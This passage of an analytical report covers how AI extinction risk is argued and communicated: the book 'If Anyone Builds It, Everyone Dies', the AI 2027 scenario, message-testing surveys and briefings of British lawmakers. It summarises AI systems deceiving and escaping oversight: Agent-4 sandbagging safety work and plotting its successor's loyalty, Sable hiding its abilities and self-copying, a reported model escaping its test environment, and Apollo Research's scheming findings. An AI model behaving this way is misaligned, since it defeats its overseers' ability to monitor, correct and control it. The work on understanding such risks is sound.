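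Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict extinction without knowing how it would happen. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, they argue, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. But people are confident about ice, and about Stockfish, because they have long experience with them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist that nobody understands AI well.

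They would reply that ignorance makes a bad outcome more likely when the target is small, and they compare the problem to landing a craft on Mars. Adler explains, in a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, so the first full test of a Mars lander is the landing. One wrong assumption can destroy the craft, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Likewise, the first full test of whether people can control a superintelligence would come once it was able to escape. This comparison is more useful than the one with the Aztecs because it identifies a claim that developers would have to disprove. They might do so if AI improves gradually and each system is a good guide to the next. MacAskill expects something like that, with earlier AIs helping to make later ones safe, and criticises the book for assuming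 a sudden jump.

### AI that builds better AI

Kokotajlo left OpenAI over concerns that it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He and his co-authors ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before settling on a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose managers decide to concentrate on AI that can do AI research.

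Each system helps build the next. The scenario measures this with a multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain finds better training methods than its staff would without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 |

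In March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for experiments that run on a limited supply of chips. By June, the company improves its methods as much in about five weeks as it normally would in a year. The supply of chips still grows at its usual rate, so AI 2027 estimates that overall AI progress is about five times as fast as normal.

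Oversight fails more gradually. OpenBrain trains its systems to be honest, but it can check their honesty only where it can identify the right answer. Elsewhere, training rewards answers that look good. Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English and uses long lists of numbers that people can't read. By September, Agent-4 does most of the company's research and secretly intends to make its successor loyal to it. When staff add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as though it had been holding back. This is suspicious but not proof, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

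In October an employee leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee decides to continue. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government, and in 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves. Their joint successor waits until it controls enough factories and robots. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way.

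In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut the link between the copies of Agent-4 and question them separately. The copies contradict one another, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement reasons in readable English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Later versions are safe, and by 2030 the world is rich and mostly peaceful, though a tiny group of people controls the AIs. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this course either.

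Readers can say exactly where they disagree with this story. They might think that a shortage of chips would slow research far more than it does in the story, or that AIs will keep reasoning in English. The scenario acknowledges that the second point matters a great deal, and says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs did keep reasoning in English.

### What each detail costs

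A scenario gives people more to check than a parable does because it includes the steps by which they would lose to AI, but any of those steps could be wrong. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, acknowledges in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says it is still valuable to work through a specific hypothesis, even an unlikely one.

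The race ending needs roughly ten things to happen:

1. AI automates programming.
2. AI automates the rest of AI research.
3. Progress speeds up enormously despite the limited supply of chips.
4. Training gives an AI aims that its developers didn't intend.
5. The AI's reasoning becomes unreadable.
6. Tests turn up suspicions but no proof.
7. The company keeps using the AI anyway.
8. The United States and China fail to agree on a pause.
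9. The two countries' AIs reach a secret bargain.
10. The resulting AI kills nearly everyone.

Suppose each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, given all the earlier ones. That figure is only illustrative, but it is quite confident for any one step. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it would be 35%. For the story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of more than 93%.

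Yet added details often make a story feel more likely, as they did for the professional forecasters asked about an invasion of Poland. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy* when people judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. In another example, from 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people. The typical estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though any flood in California is also a flood in North America. The usual explanation is that an earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to picture, and people judge by how coherent the story is.

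In the same paper, far fewer people made the mistake when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description instead of giving percentages. The experiments used descriptions a sentence or two long, and nobody seems to have tested a story as long as *AI 2027*. A long story may have the opposite effect on some readers, because one silly detail can discredit the rest.

The 11% is easy to misuse because it is the probability of this particular story, and people could also die in other ways. Steps 5, 8 and 9 aren't really necessary, since an AI might deceive people in plain English or win without a Chinese partner. Leaving out those three steps raises the figure to 21%, and other routes to disaster would raise it further.

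Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make a likely event look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that even a 50% chance at each would give him only about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his estimated chance at the fourth should go up, and it is hard to allow for this in advance. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. It could apply to AI too, because if tests have failed to expose a dangerous system, people should probably trust the remaining safeguards less. Optimists have to watch for the same problems, because a story in which everything goes well also has many steps.

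### Who read them, and what they made of them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list, which can take only several thousand sales in a week. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview with the Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance mentioned that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, which is the same reasoning the characters use in the scenario's race ending.

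Most of the former officials known to have read the book supplied praise for its cover. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, called it compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but acknowledged that this might be a failure of his own imagination. The Aztec comparison is meant to prompt a similar admission, though publishers choose such comments to sell books.

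Reviewers split partly over the parables. A sympathetic *Book Review* agreed with the book's title but would add "probably" before "dies". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the case urgent but poorly developed, and compared the chapter openings to Kipling's *Just So Stories*, fanciful tales of how animals got their features. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complained that the book offered a "daisy chain of thought experiments" when its claim needed extraordinary evidence.

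Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint most pointedly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They say a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but this one offers vague theory illustrated by long parables. The criticism is reasonable about the Aztecs and the birds, but less so about the Mars probe, because readers can check how well tests on today's AI systems predict their later behaviour.

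Nobody appears to have measured whether either work changed readers' minds, and individual readers' reactions differed. The book's middle section is a fifty-page story about an AI called Sable. It hides its abilities from its developers, copies itself to other computers, and releases a virus that causes cancer, so that people come to depend on AI for treatment. In the end its machines boil the oceans. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* says that the plot has large holes but that the story still made the book's claim easier to accept. Johnson enjoyed the story, felt that it had crossed into science fiction, and finished the book no more worried than before. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* says that the parables gave useful intuitions but that a plausible story may not be true.

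An 80,000 Hours YouTube video about *AI 2027* gained several million views in 2025, but view counts don't measure whether a video persuaded anyone. The closest evidence on persuasion comes from a film about climate change. After *The Day After Tomorrow* came out in 2004, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans and found that people who had seen it worried more about global warming than people who hadn't, even after he allowed for differences such as age and politics. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. If the film did cause the difference, it did so with a sudden ice age that scientists considered impossible, which suggests that a vivid story can move people even if it is unrealistic.

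### How the dates have held up

A dated scenario can be proved wrong publicly. In *AI 2027*, an AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over all AI research by August, and becomes superintelligent in December. Many people took 2027 as a firm prediction, but the authors meant that it was the single most likely year. The most likely year can have a probability of only 20% if every other year has less, and most of the probability can still fall in later years. The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain this.

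*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, though most of its descriptions of events were on schedule. By then the authors had moved their forecasts to later dates. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that they now expected AI to do its own research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034.

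The forecasts then began to get earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress had been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The biggest change came in November. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a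 company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the shorter forecasts to readers who work in the US government.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The authors also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts moved several years later and then earlier again within about twelve months, so they are not very stable. But people who treated the delay as a refutation were too quick, since the authors' central date is now close to the one in the original story.

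So far the comparison covers only the easier part of the forecast. Kokotajlo's team wrote in 2025 that their predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends. Nearly everything that makes the story frightening, including the secret aims, the failed oversight and the vote on Agent-4, happens in 2027 or later. Faster research would bring those events closer if they are going to happen, but it is hardly evidence that they will. The team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they would like to happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

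## Testing extinction messages against messages about jobs and children

A campaign may get only one line on a leaflet or a few seconds of somebody's attention, so it has to choose what to say. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people across the United States. They had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children came second, and messages about existential risk came last.

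### How MaxDiff works

Campaigners can't learn much from polls that ask about one worry at a time, because people say yes to most of them. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, 60% about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

The survey used *MaxDiff*, short for maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and people picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 such questions, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

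Suppose, to take a smaller case with invented numbers, that 100 people see the same four messages once.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 60 | −50 |

A message's score is how often people picked it as best minus how often they picked it as worst. Researchers often use a statistical model instead of subtraction, but the idea is the same. The scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one, so at least one message will usually score below zero even if all four are excellent.

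So the extinction message could score −50 and still have an effect. Suppose 30 in 100 people would sign a petition after seeing only the jobs message. The number who would sign after seeing only the extinction message could be 27 or zero, and the table could be the same either way, though a campaigner would act very differently in the two cases. To tell them apart, researchers could show each message to a separate random group, show another group nothing, and count signatures. A cheaper method, anchored MaxDiff, also asks people whether any of the messages would move them at all.

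An average can also hide a committed minority. In the example, ten people found the extinction message the most compelling of the four. If those ten would spend their weekends campaigning, and the 45 who chose jobs would each sign one petition, a small campaign group might prefer the ten.

### What people chose

In the real survey, the three messages about children did almost equally well, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Results for the mental health messages varied much more. People disliked one of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality appealed most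 to people aged 25 to 34.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates the result a little by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The result for 18 to 24-year-olds may be unreliable, though, because a representative sample of this size would include only about 120 people that young.

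Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk did poorly: people push away thoughts of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things that relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. The explanation about death fits their results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in enormous numbers, did better than messages about extinction. Focus groups discussing children also kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. The explanation about people's own lives fits better, because most adults can picture losing a job or a child and have seen photographs of Hiroshima.

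The test also put the extinction message at a disadvantage. To compare the messages fairly, the researchers made them all about the same length. But workers already understand how losing a job would hurt them, while the argument about extinction has several steps that don't fit into a sentence. The survey is good evidence that extinction makes a poor slogan, but there is far less evidence about longer explanations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, notes that few researchers have studied how people's views change when they hear a structured argument.

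Another weakness is that people only said what they would do. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much. The gap may be especially wide for jobs, the winning theme. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Children could be the better theme for a campaign that needs people to write to Congress.

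### A minor problem that makes other problems worse

Four months before the message test, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the study's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. It came last of all the problems surveyed, according to a comment on *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*.

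Yet in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its press release for the same survey, Seismic Foundation said that concern about AI was about to become mainstream because people expected AI to worsen almost everything else they cared about. People who wanted more regulation of AI outnumbered those content with the current rules by three to one. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI. Both readings of the survey are fair, since someone can rank AI last on a list of problems and still be angry that it worsens the problems at the top.

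Biosecurity and pandemic prevention were an exception, which is awkward for campaigners who warn of catastrophe. People expected AI to do the most good in this area, probably because most were thinking of another pandemic like Covid, but many specialists fear that AI will help someone design a deadlier virus.

The foundation also looked for groups who might act. It asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposite statements, combined the answers that tended to go together, and used software to sort people into 20 clusters. It then picked five clusters that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these in particular:

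- *Tech-Positive Urbanites*, about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a great deal and trust it more than most. They are also twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- *World Guardians*, about 31 million people, are fairly affluent, vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations. They don't feel that their own jobs are especially at risk.

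Messages about jobs seem well suited to the first group but not to the second. In the survey, 57% of World Guardians worried about AI making decisions in war. They might respond better to warnings of catastrophe than the general public does, so testing the messages on them separately would be useful.

### From chatbots to catastrophe

The study supports government action to reduce the risk of extinction, but argues that the way to get it is to campaign about chatbots and jobs instead. Anger over these issues would make AI a higher priority for voters, and politicians would respond with rules. Some of those rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, would also help protect against catastrophe. The study compares this with how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause called "the environment".

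That has happened at least once in American law. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly because of smog and other pollution that people could see and smell. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covered greenhouse gases, which almost nobody was protesting about in 1970. But that ruling came 37 years after the act, and most people who fear superintelligence think we have less time than that.

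Whether the same could happen with AI depends on the rule. Whistleblower protection would help an employee who reported a dangerous system as much as one who reported a harmful chatbot. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether a more capable system was hiding its aims, but the agency that ran the test could later use its staff and legal powers for other tests. Liability could not be enforced after extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Age limits on chatbots, or money to retrain people who lose their jobs, would do nothing to prevent extinction.

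Two California laws provide a small test of the theory. In October 2025, after the teenagers' deaths, the state passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. It doesn't deal with loss of control. Two weeks earlier, the governor had signed a separate law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including a system that escapes their control. General unease about AI may have made both laws easier to pass, but legislators wrote the earlier law specifically to address catastrophe, and concern about chatbots did not produce it by itself.

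Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall after winning age limits, and say that campaigners would have to deliberately link each everyday harm to broader rules. They also have a stake in the result. The Seismic Foundation was already promoting everyday harms before the message test, and the authors wrote all 18 messages. But they also take extinction seriously and would have had good reason to welcome an extinction message that worked.

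### The case for saying what you fear

Other people who worry about extinction think campaigners should talk about it. Nate Soares argued in a June 2025 essay that they should say what they actually believe, plainly and often. In his view, an audience will find the idea that AI could kill everyone embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, but many listeners will take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious and obvious concern. His argument rests on his own experience rather than an experiment, but it fits what psychologists know about people hiding their worries in groups.

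Campaigns can also lose people's trust. Someone who joins a campaign to protect children and later learns that its organisers mostly care about superintelligence may feel used, and opponents would gladly point this out. That objection doesn't apply to campaigners who are sincerely worried about both, as most are, but it is a reason not to conceal the larger worry.

A better argument against leading with everyday harms is that people tend to get the laws they ask for, and nobody will ask for international limits on superintelligence without having heard why they might be necessary. A legislator who has heard only about chatbots and passes a chatbot law may reasonably feel that the job is done.

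The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because they have different audiences in mind. A voter scrolling on a phone gives a message a few seconds, while a legislator may give it an hour. After a private briefing, some legislators have signed a statement that names extinction. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms, so campaigners don't have to fear that one subject will crowd out the other, at least among readers.

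### Messages that begin with jobs and end with catastrophe

A campaign could also use both kinds of message, one after the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of testing this approach, held in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six proposals, including government tests of AI systems, a duty to report serious incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

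In the first round, the part about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of the Hugging Face incident came out: an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

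This fits the idea that people need an example they can picture. It also suggests that the October 2025 ranking depended partly on timing, since campaigners then had no comparable incident to describe. But focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For instance, it added an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious also reports no comparison with a script that began with catastrophe, so we can't tell from these tests whether starting with jobs helped.

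In the study's first round, people supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely to win support for a kill switch. Conservatives liked the specific measures much better than "more regulation" in general.

Two other studies show how much a ranking depends on what researchers choose to test. Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, asked 403 people about 16 possible concerns in the same month as the MaxDiff survey. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly highest, and none was a theme in the MaxDiff survey. *UK Compass* describes a British dial test of five messages about AI policy. The strongest named who was responsible, what choice they were making, the stakes and what should be done. A sentence such as "AI could cause human extinction" covers only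 the stakes. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but they tested only three messages per theme, so they could try only a few of the ways to talk about extinction.

### Has the ranking held?

Nobody appears to have repeated the MaxDiff test since the warnings of September 2026, but polls from earlier that year mostly agree with its results. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

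The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 25% of all voters both expected extinction and left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. Persuading more people that AI will kill everyone might therefore do very little to make them vote on it.

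AI seems to have become more important to people since Seismic's survey. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Job losses were among the most common fears, but so were misuse and loss of human control, and many people described AI "taking control" without a campaigner suggesting it. The question differed from Seismic's, which asked about problems today, so the change is probably smaller than it looks. In Sweden, where Futurion (2026) ran a version of the Seismic survey, people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment, but they preferred emergency stops and independent testing before release to compensation afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues hope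 for this kind of link between everyday worries and broader rules.

CBS News found that by mid-September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked at the end of the month which of two dangers worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Weapons similarly ranked above existential risk in the MaxDiff survey. The warnings also hadn't changed what people expected from AI in daily life. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought it would do them more harm than good, about the same as in March. But 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

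Fear for jobs was growing over the same period. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered a new poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, in which jobs were still the worry that united Democrats and Republicans. Extinction may well have become a stronger message since October 2025 without overtaking jobs, the theme that beat it.

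## Briefing British and Canadian lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, spends about 45 minutes on the argument about extinction, which the message test of October 2025 covered in a single sentence. Its advisers write to legislators who have never heard of them and ask for a meeting. There they explain why many AI researchers are worried, then ask the legislator to support a short public statement.

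Most of what is known about these meetings comes from García Martínez, the adviser who leads them in Britain. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

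An earlier account by García Martínez covers the first 70 or so briefings, up to May 2025. The adviser's impression was that around 80–85% of those parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from occasionally asking a chatbot for help with something like a speech. One in three lawmakers agreed to support a statement that mentions extinction, although the staffers and MPs who first saw the wording had said nobody would.

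### Inside the meeting

García Martínez advises opening the briefing with the 2023 statement on extinction and the list of people who signed it. The parliamentarian reads down the names, sometimes stopping to say something like "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The adviser then asks what could be worrying the people who build this technology, and spends the rest of the meeting on the answer. If the adviser opened with the claim that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would naturally ask "How so?", and an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer that.

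The list gets legislators to listen, but they learn from it only that some eminent people are worried. The speaker then explains that "AI is grown, not built", meaning that an AI gets its abilities from training. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. The phrase is accurate and easy to remember, and it explains how developers can fail to understand what they have made. It doesn't explain why the result would be dangerous. People can also grow harmless things without understanding them, as farmers did with wheat for thousands of years.

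The briefings use research and official warnings as evidence of the danger itself. Advisers often rely on a 2024 paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and a two-minute video of the results. The paper found that leading models could scheme against their operators in artificial tests. Advisers also quote Peter Kyle, who as technology secretary said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A minister's words are especially useful because a backbencher from the same party can repeat them without much risk.

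García Martínez cites Yudkowsky on inferential distance and tries to replace terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. A common misunderstanding is that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. An adviser who corrects it early can avoid losing the listener later.

A parliamentarian who supports the statement will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and can't just say "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." Each briefing therefore includes a few lines short enough to repeat. There is some evidence that this works. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote that experts, including the heads of the leading AI companies, consider the extinction risk from AI "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. That is close to the line that opens the briefings,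 but it also shows how easily short lines can be exaggerated, because the 2023 statement compared priorities, not the size of the risks. ControlAI's own Canadian statement contains the same mistake.

One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to mention next steps much earlier. The smallest step is signing the statement. Supporters have also questioned ministers, made speeches and introduced colleagues. Research on frightening health messages similarly finds that they work better when they tell people what to do.

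A lawmaker's party affected the meetings less than García Martínez had expected. It mattered more whether the lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on another problem that requires international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child working in technology.

### What gets in the way

The most basic obstacle is lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a week reading about AI. This also helps explain why cold emails worked better than García Martínez had expected, since a free explanation is more useful to an office that has no time to research the subject itself.

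Many people in Parliament had also found chatbots unimpressive. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys what is coming better than any polished pitch. It probably does, but it is evidence that machines are improving, not that people will lose control of them.

Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, saying, "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the board had gone. The board had not accused him of building a dangerous system, but the episode showed how little power it had once staff and investors sided with him.

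Some lawmakers thought the problem was hopeless. One pointed out that governments had not managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. The suggested reply is that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act before then. This is a good reason to act early, but the lawmaker's complaint was really that governments are bad at controlling technology companies, and acting early does not make them better at it. A stronger answer would be that a few companies with enormous data centres are easier to police than millions of people uploading videos.

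Campaigners also compete with the AI industry for influence. lgonza, of a volunteer network called Torchbearer Community, and a co-author checked official records of ministers' meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found at least 530 meetings about AI with companies or others in favour of the technology, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone from outside the industry. Companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers, so the two sides were mostly talking to different people. But the companies had much better access to the people who mattered most, because ministers decide which bills the government will support.

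### How support grew

García Martínez divides the British campaign into three stages. Winning the first ten or so supporters was the hardest, because an early signer had no colleagues to point to and risked looking foolish. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote in.

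One would expect this if embarrassment had been holding people back, as it may have done in the smoke-filled room, because each new name makes the next signature less risky. The cumulative conversion rate also rose, from one in three in the first 70 or so briefings to 48.5% by May 2026. Unless people from the early meetings signed late, well over half of the later briefings must have led to a signature.

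By May 5, 2026, the statement had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The 48.5% rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, so the rate implies that about 80 signatures came from briefings and the other 45 or so from people who weren't briefed. Lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails.

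The claim that the campaign was spreading "faster and faster" in early 2026 fits the signatures less well. The early conversion rate implies about two dozen supporters in May 2025. ControlAI passed 100 in December, a gain of about eleven a month. The next 25 took five months, and in late July the published total was still "more than 125". The people easiest to persuade may have signed first. ControlAI had also begun asking existing supporters to do more than sign, which would not appear in a count of names.

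Lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their network works with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found it. Their comparison also counts peers and devolved politicians. The campaign looks less unusual if only MPs are counted, who made up about half of the 93 politicians at Westminster.

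| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5½ years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | about 3½ years | about 118 |

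The other three campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Climate change and Europe were already familiar subjects, and before the People's Pledge began, polls showed 61% support for a referendum. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there, and a subject that most members had never discussed. Getting about 7% of the House of Commons to sign was not a record, but it was impressive under those conditions.

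### What the signers agreed to

The British statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then says that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that the government keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

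The word "extinction" appears in the statement only in an account of what other people said. That account is accurate even if those people are wrong, so a legislator could sign while privately putting the risk close to zero. The request was also mild, since Labour had promised such regulation before it won the 2024 election and its MPs were asking their own government to keep that promise.

People had different reasons for signing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who became one of the campaign's leading voices, called superintelligence an existential risk in an interview with Fortune's Kamal Ahmed, but she also worried that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). For her, success would include serious investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat. These aims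 are compatible, but a legislator who cares mainly about investment might not vote for strict limits on AI companies.

### From signatures to a bill

The campaign's supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax opened a debate in the Lords on January 8, 2026, by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, including extinction, and suggested that they might have only about five years to do so. The transcript on Westminster Brief shows that, in the same debate, a peer asked the government to recognise the extinction threat publicly, prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain, and seek an international ban.

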